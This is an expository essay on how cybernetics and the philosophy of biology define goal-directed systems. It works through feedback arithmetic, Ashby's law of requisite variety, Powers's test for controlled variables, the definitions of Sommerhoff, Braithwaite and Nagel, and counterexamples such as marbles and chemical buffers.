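The participants wanted the term partly because it let them reclaim an old idea. McCulloch defended Aristotle, who he thought had never supposed that the future acts on the present. They also wanted to apply the idea more widely, and they heard examples from ecology, cultural anthropology and the study of public opinion. McCulloch hoped that people might build a world society with enough negative feedback to prevent another war. But he cautioned that although feedback clearly occurred in these fields, it was not always negative, and that it would take years of data to find out whether it explained why groups are stable or seem to have purposes.

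One of McCulloch's examples makes it hard to describe an animal by a single goal function. When rats are deprived of food and sex to the right degree, nearly all of them prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. These preferences form a circle, so no single scale can rank all three. McCulloch concluded that an animal contains several teleological mechanisms whose ends have no common measure, and that connections between the mechanisms determine which one prevails. He gave no figures for the rats, so it is hard to say how firm the result was, but his conclusion is plausible. A separate goal function for each mechanism would still fit the behavioural definition.

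### A feedback loop in algebra

The arithmetic of a simple loop shows how a present error can produce a steady outcome. Let d be what the outcome would be if the system did nothing, r the target, u the system's action and y the outcome that results. Then

y = d + u

u = −K(y − r)

The first equation says that the action adds to whatever the surroundings are doing. The second says that the action opposes the error, y − r, with a strength K, known as the gain. Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = d − Ky + Kr, and collecting the terms in y gives

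y = (d + Kr) / (1 + K)

If K is 9, the outcome is nine-tenths of the target plus one-tenth of d. A disturbance that raises d by 10 units raises the outcome by only 1, because the action falls by 9. Since d is the inert baseline, the formula also shows how far the system moves the outcome from that baseline. With a fixed target, the outcome varies a tenth as much as it would without the system, so its variance is a hundredth as large.

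The loop does not quite reach its target. If r is 20 and d is 0, the outcome settles at 18. An error of 2 must remain because the error drives the action, and the gain of 9 times 2 gives 18. A gain of 99 would bring the outcome to 19.8, but no finite gain would close the gap. Engineers usually correct this by making the action keep growing as long as any error remains.

The minus sign is essential. Suppose the action reinforces the error at half its strength, so that u = 0.5(y − r). Then y = 2d − r, and a disturbance of 10 moves the outcome by 20.

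All of this assumes that the loop settles down, which depends on how quickly it acts. Suppose the target is 0, a disturbance of 10 arrives, and the system corrects itself in separate jumps with a gain of 9. The error of 10 produces an action of −90, which takes the outcome to −80. The next action is 720, which takes the outcome to 730. The psychologist William Powers showed in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that such a loop can settle if its action moves only part of the way towards its new value at each step. With a gain of 9, a tenth of the way is ideal. The action goes from 0 to −9, the outcome goes to 1, and both stay there. If the action moves a fifth of the way or more, the swings never die out, much like those of the patient with the glass.

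### Essential variables and requisite variety

In the equations, u can take any value, but real systems have a limited repertoire. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out what follows from this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), starting from survival. We would say that a mouse has survived its escape from a cat whatever its posture, and whether it has two ears or one, but not if it is in four pieces. Survival therefore means staying within a certain set of states. We can often define these states by *essential variables*, such as an animal's blood volume, which must stay within limits for the animal to live. Under the behavioural definition, keeping an essential variable within its limits is a reachable goal.

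Ashby thought of a regulator as something that stops disturbances from showing up in the essential variables. If an air conditioner works perfectly, a person sitting inside with the blinds drawn can't tell anything about the weather from the temperature of the room. In this sense, the environment does not explain the outcome. This property alone does not identify goals, because Ashby also counted a tortoise's shell, which just blocks bites and blows, as a regulator. He was mostly interested in active defence, like that of a fencer who watches his opponent and parries.

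A regulator needs enough different responses, just as a fencer needs enough different parries. Suppose that nine kinds of weather would leave a greenhouse between 1 and 9 degrees too hot, and that a fan has three settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 1 or 2 degrees. The table shows how many degrees too hot the greenhouse is for each combination of weather and fan setting. The last column shows the results of a plan that leaves as few different outcomes as possible.

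| Weather | Fan removes 0 | Fan removes 1 | Fan removes 2 | Outcome under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

No plan can leave fewer than three outcomes across the nine kinds of weather, because each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns and so can result from at most three kinds of weather. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety" and called it the law of requisite variety.

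The result depends on no outcome appearing twice in the same column, which means that if the regulator always responded in the same way, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. When some disturbances would lead to the same outcome, the regulator has less to do. If thick glass made the nine kinds of weather equivalent in groups of three, each outcome could appear three times in a column, and the minimum would fall from three outcomes to one. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this passive reduction "buffering".

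Even when the condition holds, the regulator may not be able to reach the minimum. In Ashby's example, a table of letters with nine rows and three columns, the minimum is again three, but the best choices leave five different letters. The law also doesn't measure how good the outcomes are. Under the plan for the greenhouse, the temperature is never exactly right, although removing 1 degree in the mildest weather would make it so.

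Ashby pointed out that no experiment could overturn the law, because the law concerns which arrangements of a table are possible. It still helps us judge claims about goals, because it limits the set of environments in which a system can have one. If someone reports that this fan keeps the greenhouse at a single temperature in all nine kinds of weather, either the report is wrong or something besides the fan is offsetting the differences in weather. The regulator also needs information about the weather, directly or through the temperature, to choose the right setting. This doesn't settle whether it must also contain a model of the weather.

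### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Ashby's law does not specify which variable to look at. He gave the example of a searchlight following an aircraft. The searchlight's angle to the ground varies widely, while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero.

Powers devised a way to look for the variable that a system controls. He believed that psychologists had wrongly assumed that control systems control their output. In his view, they control their input, the quantity they sense, as a thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor. In living things, a "reference signal" inside the organism sets the target, and Powers said this was another name for a purpose.

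To use his test, an experimenter picks a variable that the system might be controlling and disturbs it. The experimenter predicts how much the variable would change if the system were not controlling it, and compares this prediction with the actual change. If the variable changes much less than predicted, something is opposing the disturbance. The experimenter then has to check that the system can sense the variable, and that it loses control of the variable when it can't sense it.

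Suppose a rat gets a pellet of food for every ten presses of a lever, and earns six pellets a minute by pressing 60 times. The experimenter suspects that the rat is controlling the rate at which food arrives, and tests this by adding four free pellets a minute. A rat that is not controlling the rate should keep pressing 60 times a minute and get ten pellets, while one that is should press only 20 times and still get six. With six free pellets a minute, the controlling rat should stop pressing. These numbers are invented, but Powers reported that earlier research agreed with the last prediction.

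His own experiments used a screen and a handle. In one of them, a practised volunteer saw four short bars of light side by side, each drifting up and down under a different random disturbance. Moving the handle shifted all four bars by the same amount, two of them in one direction and two in the other. The volunteer could not sense the disturbances except through the bars. Powers asked the volunteer to choose any one bar and hold it as steady as possible. He could then find out which bar it was from the record of movements, using a measure of stability:

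S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

V_obs is the variance of the bar's position that Powers observed. V_exp is the variance he would have expected if the handle's movements had nothing to do with that bar's disturbance, which is the sum of the variances that the movements and the disturbance would each have caused alone. S is 0 when V_obs and V_exp are equal, which gives no sign of control, and negative when the bar moves less than expected. In the loop with a gain of 9, if the disturbance has a variance of 100, the action has a variance of 81, so V_exp is 181. V_obs is only 1, so S is about −12.

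For the bar the volunteer was holding steady, S was typically between −4 and −9, which means the bar varied between a fifth and a tenth as much as expected. For the other three bars, S was between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. The volunteer lost control of the chosen bar when Powers covered it with cardboard, but covering the others made no difference.

Powers's comparison uses roughly the random baseline. A similar later demonstration, *Nature of Control*, uses the inert baseline. It reports stability as a simple ratio of expected to observed variation, so a value of 1 means no control. Its measure and Powers's can give different values for the same performance.

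In these experiments, the handle's position typically had a correlation stronger than 0.99 with the disturbance, which the volunteer could not see, but usually below 0.1 with the controlled bar, which the volunteer was watching. A psychologist looking for the stimulus that explained the hand movements would dismiss the bar, even though the disturbance could reach the volunteer only through it. When the loop controls the bar well, the action almost exactly opposes the disturbance, so hardly any of the disturbance remains visible in the bar's movement.

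In another experiment, with a single bar, Powers changed the link between the handle and the bar so that the same hand movement had a larger effect near the edges of the screen than in the middle. Most people noticed nothing and held the bar just as steady, but the curve relating their hand movements to the disturbance changed shape in exactly the way the new link required. The curve's shape was therefore a fact about the apparatus, although it looked like a law of the person's behaviour. The person kept the bar still at a position the apparatus did not determine, and when Powers asked people to hold it somewhere else, they did so equally well.

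In these demonstrations, Powers asked practised volunteers to keep something steady. The results show that the test can detect a goal when there is one, but not how much of everyday behaviour has goals of this kind. Marken reports that laboratory tests for controlled variables still typically use tracking tasks like these.

The test also works only if someone thinks of the right variable. Powers asked some volunteers to hold any other feature of the four bars constant, and they could, for example, keep two bars level with each other while both drifted up and down. An experimenter who tested each bar's position separately could miss what the volunteer was doing. Powers counted at least 16 features that a person could control with one handle, though only one at a time.

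### Taylor's objection

Long before Powers's experiments, the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the cyberneticians' notion of purpose was far too broad. *Philosophy of Science* published his criticism of their 1943 essay in 1950, along with a reply and a rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to most of the essay, including its criteria for distinguishing purposeful behaviour from other behaviour, its definition of behaviour, its use of the word "correlation" and its claim that a system may reach a final condition.

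It is easy to see why critics attacked these phrases. Suppose a clockwork car runs across a kitchen floor until it hits a wall and stops. Its behaviour is active, because its own spring supplies the energy, and its final condition is a definite position relative to another object. The definition of purposeful behaviour therefore allows an observer to interpret the wall as its goal. Even the clock, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had excluded, eventually runs down. If it stops at midnight, it has reached a final condition with a definite correlation in time. Yet a system with a maintenance goal, such as an animal regulating its temperature, never reaches a final condition.

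In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener defended and tried to make more precise the idea that an observer can recognise purpose in what an object does, and that the same standard applies to machines and living things. They had already conceded in the 1943 essay that its definition of purposeful behaviour was vague, so Taylor's objection weakens that definition more than the narrower notion of teleological behaviour. The toy car gets no signals from the wall that correct its course, and if someone nudges it, it carries on in the new direction. The behavioural definition also excludes the car, because although it may end up against a wall in every kitchen, so would a car that turned at random. Powers's test would also find no control, since a car that was not controlling anything would be expected to end up at a wall too.

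Requiring feedback would not satisfy a critic who thinks a purpose must involve a desire or a thought. The homing torpedo would still qualify, whether the goal is its own or its builders'. The 1943 essay is also open to this criticism on its own terms, because it based the concept of purpose on our awareness of our voluntary acts but then offered a criterion that leaves awareness out. A woman standing at a bus stop knows what she is waiting for without observing herself, while an onlooker might need to see several buses go past before working it out. The onlooker's method may well lead to the same answer, but the onlooker's evidence differs from the woman's knowledge, and a behavioural definition has to specify which of them it describes.

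Requiring feedback also excludes some behaviour that seems goal-directed. The snake's strike reaches the frog from many starting positions, and a strike in a random direction would usually miss. It is hard to deny that the snake is trying to catch the frog, even if nothing can correct the strike once it has started.

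## How did philosophers of biology define goal-directed systems?

From about 1950, several writers tried to define goal-directedness in a way that covered both animals, such as snakes, and machines, such as homing torpedoes. The most detailed attempts came from the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes such theories as broadly reductionist, because they accept that goal-directedness is real but explain it by patterns of behaviour that can be described without mentioning goals. They also treat it as a fact about how a system works now, so a machine that came together by accident could have a goal if it behaved in the right way.

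### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff analysed the fit between what an organism does and what its circumstances require. Suppose a frog may sit on either side of a snake, and the snake can strike to either side.

| | Snake strikes left | Snake strikes right |
|---|---|---|
| Frog on the left | Caught | Missed |
| Frog on the right | Missed | Caught |

To catch frogs reliably, the snake has to produce the two matched combinations and avoid the others. It can do this because the frog's position just before the strike largely determines where the frog will be when the strike arrives and also determines, through the snake's eyes, which way the snake strikes. Sommerhoff called this arrangement a *directive correlation*.

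His definition has four elements. The shared earlier cause, which he called the coenetic variable, is the frog's position before the strike. The environmental variable is the frog's position a moment later, and the response is the direction of the strike at that same moment. The focal condition is the outcome that follows, here the catching of the frog. The response is directively correlated with the environmental variable if changing the shared cause, within some set of values, changes both of them, and if the resulting pairs are the only ones that lead to the focal condition. Let v(c) be the value of the environmental variable when the shared cause has the value c, and let a(c′) be the response that the system makes when the shared cause has the value c′. Then, for all c and c′ in the set,

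v(c) and a(c′) together lead to the focal condition if and only if c = c′

The formula covers combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a strike to the left at a frog that has been on the right all along. Someone who only watched the snake would see it succeed. To find out what a mismatched strike does, they would have to interfere, perhaps with a mirror. Because the formula covers such combinations, the definition excludes lucky matches. In a ditch where every frog sits on the left, a snake that can only strike left will catch them all, but if someone moves a frog to the right, the snake will still strike left.

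A response can fit something without being a reaction to it. In snowshoe hares, the shortening days of autumn trigger the change to a white coat. The same change of season brings the snow, so the coat matches the ground even though the hare has not reacted to snow. If the snow comes late, the hare is white against brown earth. Directive correlation therefore covers preparation as well as correction, and it can include the snake because it doesn't require a signal from the goal during the action.

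Under the behavioural definition, the goal function is 1 if the snake catches the frog and 0 if it does not, and each value of the shared cause gives a different environment. The mismatched pairs serve as a baseline. A snake that struck at random would catch half the frogs if there were two possible positions, and an eighth if there were eight. Directive correlation therefore comes in degrees, since a match across many values of the shared cause is a greater achievement than a match across two. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, if each direction of strike catches a frog in only one position, the snake needs at least as many directions as the frog has positions to catch it in all of them.

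Taken literally, the definition is too strict. A person who comes home to a cold house can keep warm by lighting a fire or putting on a coat, so no single response matches the cold. Grouping responses that have the same effect could solve this. The behavioural definition avoids the problem because it only requires the system to do much better than the baseline, which it can still do when some mismatched pairs succeed.

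The formula also gives no reason to attribute the goal to the snake rather than the frog, because if the strike matches the frog's position, then the frog's position matches the strike. To find out which animal has the goal, someone has to interfere with one at a time. Moving the frog before the strike changes where the snake aims, but turning the snake's head does not make the frog hop into its path.

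### Braithwaite's plasticity and variancy

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Braithwaite leaves out the shared cause and considers the range of conditions in which a system reaches its goal. Biologists already knew the idea. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* includes the zoologist E. S. Russell's rules for goal-directed activity. Russell held that an organism can reach the same goal in different ways and from different starting points, so the end is more constant than the means. He added that if an organism normally combines several methods and one fails, it may compensate by relying more on the others.

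Braithwaite turned this into a definition. A system's given initial state and the conditions around it, which he called field conditions, together determine a chain of events. Under some field conditions, the chain ends in a particular kind of event, the goal. The system's *variancy* with respect to that goal is the set of all field conditions under which it reaches the goal. The system is *plastic* if this set has more than one member, so that it can reach the goal under different field conditions, often by different chains of events.

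Suppose three tunnels lead from a rat's nest to some food, and each may be open or blocked. There are eight possible arrangements, and in seven of them at least one tunnel is open. A rat that tries every tunnel in turn reaches the food in all seven. A rat that tries only the left and middle tunnels reaches it in six, and a rat that uses only the left tunnel reaches it in four.

All these rats are plastic, but to different degrees. They are easy to rank, because each rat succeeds wherever the next one does and in some other arrangements too. A rat that uses only the left tunnel is harder to compare with one that uses only the right, because each succeeds in four arrangements but not the same four. Counting arrangements would not help much, since the result depends on how finely we divide them. If we distinguish ten ways the left tunnel can be open, the left-tunnel rat seems to have the larger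 variancy. In most real cases we would have to weight the conditions, for instance by how often the animal meets them.

The example also shows that Braithwaite's definition lacks a baseline for comparing the rat's success with chance. Suppose another rat picks a tunnel at random and gives up if it is blocked. Across the seven arrangements, its average chance of success is four in seven, the same as for the rat that always goes left. The left-tunnel rat is plastic with respect to food, but it does no better than chance, and "runs down the left tunnel" describes it more accurately than "finds the food".

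The behavioural definition also differs from Braithwaite's in that an observer first chooses a set of environments and then checks whether the system succeeds in all of them. Braithwaite starts with the goal and collects the environments in which the system achieves it, which make up its variancy. If the thermostat fails when it is −40 degrees outdoors, we have found a limit of its variancy.

Braithwaite used the variancy, the range of conditions in which a system reaches its goal, to explain why goals are worth mentioning. If we know from experience that a rat reaches food in a wide range of conditions, and tomorrow's conditions will probably fall within that range, we can predict that it will reach food tomorrow without knowing which tunnels will be open or how its brain works. Someone who could already calculate the rat's path from its physiology would gain much less from knowing its goal.

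In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that this reasoning deals poorly with failure because it rests on past success. On a day when all three tunnels are blocked, the rat may still set out for food, but that day lies outside its variancy. According to Tugby, the obvious repair is to appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances, as with the deer at the dry stream. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield suggested a general version on behalf of theories like Braithwaite's, in which the behaviour would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacles.

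Tugby doubts that anyone can state this proviso usefully. A full list of possible obstacles would never end, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim is only that the rat would have succeeded unless something stopped it, which would be true of any system and any outcome. The behavioural definition partly avoids this problem because the observer has to specify the environments in advance. But the claim then applies only to those environments, and the definition includes no rule for choosing them.

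### Nagel's compensating variables

Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) describes a goal-directed system as one whose parts compensate for changes in one another, whereas Sommerhoff and Braithwaite could treat the snake or the rat as a single thing that responds.

Nagel defined goal-directed systems by how they maintain a property, such as a steady temperature, that depends on the combined values of several variables. He called a change in one variable that would by itself destroy the property a "primary variation", and changes in the other variables that preserve or restore the property "adaptive variations". A system is "directively organised" with respect to the property if it can produce adaptive variations for some range of primary variations.

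Tugby uses human body temperature to illustrate theories of this kind, and some simplified arithmetic shows how such a system works. Suppose a resting person produces 100 watts of heat and loses 10 watts for every degree by which the body is warmer than the air. The body settles at the temperature where production and loss are equal, so

body temperature = air temperature + (heat produced ÷ heat lost per degree)

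In air at 27 degrees, this gives a body temperature of 37 degrees. If the air cools to 17 degrees, the body can respond by narrowing the blood vessels in the skin, which cuts the heat lost per degree to 7 watts, and by shivering, which raises heat production to 140 watts. The table uses these invented numbers to show the temperature at which the body would eventually settle in each case.

| Blood vessels | Muscles | Heat lost per degree (watts) | Heat produced (watts) | Body temperature |
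|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Relaxed | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| Narrowed | Relaxed | 7 | 100 | 31.3 |
| Unchanged | Shivering | 10 | 140 | 31 |
| Narrowed | Shivering | 7 | 140 | 37 |

Either response alone would leave the person dangerously cold, but together they hold the temperature at 37 degrees. Other combinations would also work at this air temperature, as long as the body produces 20 times as many watts as it loses per degree. In a room at 27 degrees, the same narrowed vessels and constant shivering would raise the body to 47 degrees, which could kill the person.

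The first row, the baseline, shows what would happen if the air cooled and nothing in the body changed. Nagel's definition includes this comparison because it defines a primary variation as a change that would destroy the property if nothing compensated for it. His account also allows for degrees of goal-directedness. One body may cope with a wider range of air temperatures than another, or may still cope after one of its responses fails.

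Nagel returned to the subject in two lectures published in 1977, using the water content of blood as an example. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. Both rates change when an animal drinks or sweats, so the water content stays near 90 per cent. Nagel now identified goal-directed behaviour by two main signs. It is *plastic*, meaning that the system can reach the same state by alternative paths or from different starting points, and *persistent*, meaning that the system adjusts to disturbances that could keep it from that state.

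In the same lectures, Nagel argued against Mayr's view that goal-directed processes are the ones controlled by a program. He accepted that a program controls the knee-jerk reflex, but he did not think the reflex was goal-directed. He also argued that people recognise goal-directed behaviour before they know of any program, which Mayr had granted. The philosopher Samir Okasha replies in *Goal attributions in biology* that this second argument confuses how we can tell that a process has a goal with what having a goal consists in. The reply seems right, and it also applies to the behavioural definition, because behaviour may be our best evidence for goals without being what goals consist of.

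### Variables that could have varied independently

A system can seem to compensate for a change without being goal-directed, as a sealed cylinder of gas shows. If someone pushes in the piston until the volume has halved, while the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles. Pressure multiplied by volume therefore stays constant, as though the rise in pressure were making up for the lost volume. But the gas does not have the goal of keeping this product constant, because at a given temperature the laws of physics allow only one pressure for each volume.

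Nagel excluded such cases by requiring the variables to be independent, a condition he also called orthogonality. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The body meets this condition because narrowed blood vessels can occur with relaxed muscles, and shivering can occur with wide vessels. A general anaesthetic weakens both responses to cold, and patients cool down during operations. The working body brings about the match between heat production and heat loss, and a body can exist without that match.

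Bedau points out that Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. If he meant the ones that disturb the system and the ones that restore it, the condition seems to exclude the systems he wanted to include. In a healthy body, greater heat loss regularly leads to greater heat production, so the two are not independent. Nagel revised the condition after Woodfield criticised his earlier position. The revised condition requires disturbing and restoring variables to be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about.

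Nagel's example was the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. Its two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. No law of nature links the engine's speed to the position of the arms. The link depends on how the parts are connected, so when the governor is disconnected, any speed is compatible with any position. Nagel wrote that if the link were a law of nature, we could no longer describe the system as goal-directed.

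The revised condition suggests an experiment in which we disconnect the system's parts. If the regularity disappears, it depended on the system's organisation. This is similar to comparing the system with a baseline. Philosophers dispute, however, whether the condition excludes marbles and pendulums.

Nagel defined independence in terms of the *known* laws of nature and accepted that this made independence relative to the science of the time, as his former student Patrick Suppes explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. Nagel had already observed in 1961 that scientists sometimes change their minds about which systems are teleological. Before Newton, for instance, people who believed that everything has its natural place thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were directed towards goals.

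We can accept this history without making goals depend on what people know. If physicists discovered a law that had always linked the governor's arms to the engine's speed, it would be more natural to conclude that the governor had never had a goal than that it lost its goal when the law was discovered.

Nagel also argued that describing things by their ends is not unique to biology. According to Suppes, he noted that physicists can formulate classical mechanics in teleological language using extremal principles. Under one such principle, a thrown ball follows the path that minimizes a certain quantity calculated over the whole flight. The ball does this without compensating for anything, so being able to describe a system in terms of ends does not show that it has a goal.

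### How the definitions compare

| | What has to hold | What it requires inside the system | Baseline | What comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerhoff | Response and environment match because of a shared earlier cause | Some link from the shared cause to the response | The mismatched pairs | The range of the shared cause |
| Braithwaite | The system reaches the same end under different conditions | Nothing in particular | None | The size of the variancy |
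| Nagel | Some variables change to offset changes in others | Parts that could have varied independently | The disturbance without the compensation | The range of disturbances the system can offset |

Suppose a locked box stays at 12 degrees inside throughout the year. That alone makes it plastic in Braithwaite's sense. To apply Sommerhoff's definition, an observer would have to find that some activity of the box changes with the weather, and that the inside would not stay at 12 degrees if the activity did not match the weather. To apply Nagel's, they would have to open the box and see how its parts are connected. A box containing a heater, a cooler and a thermostat meets all three definitions, while an ordinary box of wine in a deep cellar meets only Braithwaite's.

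The behavioural definition classifies the wine the same way as Sommerhoff's and Nagel's definitions do, because any box in that cellar would be at 12 degrees. But like Braithwaite's, it can be applied without opening the box. An observer could put a box with its thermostat switched off in the same places and compare the temperatures. This makes the definition easier to apply to an animal whose physiology nobody understands, but it explains less about why the animal succeeds.

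All three definitions are mainly designed for goals that can be reached. Biologists commonly made the same assumption. In the extracts from the Nature Institute, one of Russell's headings is "The Goal is a Terminus of Action", and he gives the example of a rat that stops eating a particular food once it has satisfied its appetite. Mayr also thought that a goal-directed process has an end point where it stops. But Okasha reports that one of Mayr's examples was a bacterium whose goal is to reach an area of higher oxygen. "Higher" specifies a direction, so this goal is directional unless the bacterium stops at some oxygen level.

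Sommerhoff's definition can cover directional goals with a small change. For the bacterium in the narrow channel, the focal condition can be that the nutrient around it is more concentrated a moment from now. To meet this condition, the bacterium has to keep going if it is swimming up the gradient and turn round if it is swimming down. The other two combinations make the concentration fall, so the table has the same pattern as the one for the snake and the frog. The shared cause is the direction in which the bacterium has just been swimming, which affects its current heading and, through the change in concentration it senses, whether it turns. But the bacterium sometimes turns while the concentration is still rising, so the correlation has to be probabilistic.

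Braithwaite's definition is harder than Nagel's to apply to a bacterium swimming up a concentration gradient, because his chain of events ends when the system reaches the goal. We could count every small rise in concentration as a goal, but the bacterium would then reach its goal thousands of times and keep swimming. On Nagel's account, we could treat "the concentration is rising" as the property that the system maintains. This works as long as the bacterium responds to a fall by restoring the rise, but at the top of the gradient the property disappears even though nothing has gone wrong. The definition of a directional goal allows for this by including only environments in which the goal function can still rise.

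### From goals to functions, and partly back

Until about the 1970s, philosophers of biology gave goals and functions similar amounts of attention and often discussed them together. Since then, functions have remained a central topic, but philosophers have paid relatively little attention to goal-directedness. Okasha suggests several reasons for this. Cybernetics had become less prominent, and nobody had solved the problems with the main definitions of goal-directedness. Biologists also talk about functions constantly but rarely about goals, so philosophers who saw their job as analysing the terms of science had more reason to study functions.

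Functions also seemed to offer something that these definitions of goals did not. Garson explains in *Function and Teleology* that a statement about a function appears to explain why a part is there, and it sets a standard that the part can fail to meet. A diseased kidney still has the function of filtering blood, even though it filters badly. If we considered only its present behaviour, we could say that it no longer keeps the blood clean, but it would be hard to explain why this counts as a malfunction.

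On what Garson calls the etiological view, a part's function depends on its history. Kidneys exist today because earlier kidneys filtered blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a throbbing sound, because natural selection favoured hearts for their pumping. On the rival "consequentialist" view, a part's function depends on what it contributes to some important activity of the whole, such as staying alive.

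This probably also made goals seem less necessary. Nagel believed that functions depend on goals, so anyone who agreed with him needed a theory of goals to explain functions. If natural selection could explain functions directly, philosophers could explain them without a theory of goals.

But a theory of functions does not determine which goals a system has. The philosopher Larry Wright, who helped develop the historical approach, gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. He thought their goal was to keep the light around them fairly constant, which biologists could test with artificial lights, while the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha replies that the movement more probably evolved because it helps the plankton avoid predators, but he agrees that the goal and the function can differ. If an experimenter shone a lamp into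 a tank with no predators, the plankton would presumably still follow the light. The behavioural definition identifies their goal from this behaviour, which natural selection explains.

The older question has returned on a smaller scale in several areas, including work that draws on the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's state changes over time. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) explains plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and other supposed signs of a goal by treating a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium" attractor. This is a state, or a pattern of change, that the system moves towards and can maintain only while energy or matter flows through it. A perturbation does not divert the system permanently as long as the system stays within the "basin of attraction", the set of states from which it moves back to the attractor. The basin is much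 like Braithwaite's variancy, except that it contains states of the system instead of conditions in its environment.

The same work argues that attractors of this kind tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, and it uses the resulting self-maintaining networks as an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems and of the origin of life. This would help explain how anything came to be goal-directed before there was natural selection or an engineer, a question that Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel left open. Requiring a flow of energy also rules out a system that has come to rest, though it does not show that every system with such a flow has a goal.

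Philosophers have also returned to the topic by studying dispositions, such as fragility or solubility. Tugby argues that attempts to define goals by what a system *would* do have run into the same problems as attempts to define fragility by what a glass would do if someone struck it. Many philosophers responded to those problems by accepting dispositions as real features of things, and Tugby explores the same response for goals. Others look for the source of a system's direction in the larger structures or "fields" that surround it.

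In biology, the revival has often consisted of claims that organisms are agents and that neither their mechanisms nor natural selection can explain their agency. *Biological agency* rejects these claims because it finds no evidence that the idea of agency can advance experimental research. It argues that feedback mechanisms at several scales, which evolve through natural selection, explain the same phenomena better. This is an objection to agency as an extra explanation. It does not count against the definitions from the 1950s and 1960s, since Nagel would have counted many of these mechanisms as clear examples of goal-directed systems.

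## Which cases does the behavioural definition seem to get wrong?

Critics of behavioural accounts of goals have mostly argued from counterexamples. A marble settling in a bowl seems to meet the definition although it has no goal, while a cat seems to have a goal when it waits at an empty mouse hole and catches nothing. Another worry is that any animal that meets the definition for one outcome also meets it for dozens of others, such as getting tired.

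### Marbles, pendulums and buffers

A marble flicked up the side of a bowl rolls back and eventually settles at the bottom. It does this from any starting point inside the rim and after any push too weak to send it over the edge, so its behaviour is both plastic and persistent. A pendulum that swings in a gust of wind and then comes to rest behaves similarly. Bedau calls the difficulty of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel took it seriously because things that return to an equilibrium are very common, and if they all had goals, saying that something had a goal would tell us very little about it.

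Chemical buffers, which are solutions that resist changes in acidity, are a harder case. One example is a litre of water containing 0.1 moles each of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and sodium acetate. The acetate takes up nearly all of any strong acid added, and the acetic acid neutralises added alkali. The table compares this buffer with a litre of salt water, using pH, a scale on which lower numbers mean more acidic.

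| Added to the litre | pH of the salt water | pH of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 moles of hydrochloric acid | 2 | 4.67 |
| Nothing | 7 | 4.76 |
| 0.01 moles of sodium hydroxide | 12 | 4.85 |

The salt water's pH ranges over ten units, while the buffer's ranges over less than a fifth of a unit. These results look much like those for the thermostat. The buffer even has a similar limit, since it stops working once the added acid has used up the acetate.

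Nagel's condition, that the variables could have varied independently, excludes all three cases in their simplest form. When a one-kilogram pendulum bob is 10 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of about 1.7 newtons, and no other force is possible at that angle. The slope of the bowl under the marble also fixes the force on it. In the buffer, a law of chemical equilibrium allows only one pH for each ratio of acetate to acetic acid.

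Bedau responded by imagining slightly more complicated pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Gravity and temperature both affect it, and neither determines the other, so it passes if Nagel's condition requires only two independent variables. Another pendulum has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so two independent forces bring it back to the middle, and it passes even if only restoring forces count. Yet neither pendulum has a goal. Most real pendulums raise the same problem, because changes in air resistance or in the length of the string affect them too.

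Nagel's revised condition, which looks more promising, is that disconnecting a system's parts should destroy its balance. Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl meets this condition too, because shattering the bowl destroys the marble's balance.

### What would an inert marble be?

To apply the behavioural definition to a marble, we have to decide what an inert marble would be, since that is the baseline. The simplest answer is that the marble is already inert, like the stone on the hillside, because nothing powers it. It then does not differ from its baseline. An absent marble cannot serve as the baseline because it has no position to compare. A marble that jumped about at random would spend less time at the bottom than the real one, but it would be active in a way the real marble never was.

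This deals with the marble considered alone. But if the system is the marble and the bowl together, we could compare it with a marble on a flat plate, which does not return to the middle after a push. The buffer raises the same problem, since it keeps its pH far steadier than salt water does.

The plate and the salt water are flawed baselines because they are different objects from the bowl and the buffer, rather than the same objects with their responses disabled. The random baselines for the thermostat and the bacterium kept all the parts of those systems in place, but nobody can make acetate in water take up acid at random. This suggests a stricter rule, that the baseline must always keep the system's parts and activity and break only the link between disturbance and response. Under this rule, a system does not have a goal if no such baseline is possible.

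The stricter rule gives Nagel's condition a clearer purpose, because we can break the link only if the disturbance and the response could have varied independently. It is also unlikely to exclude much that we want to keep, since Tugby finds it hard to think of any system with negative feedback that fails the condition.

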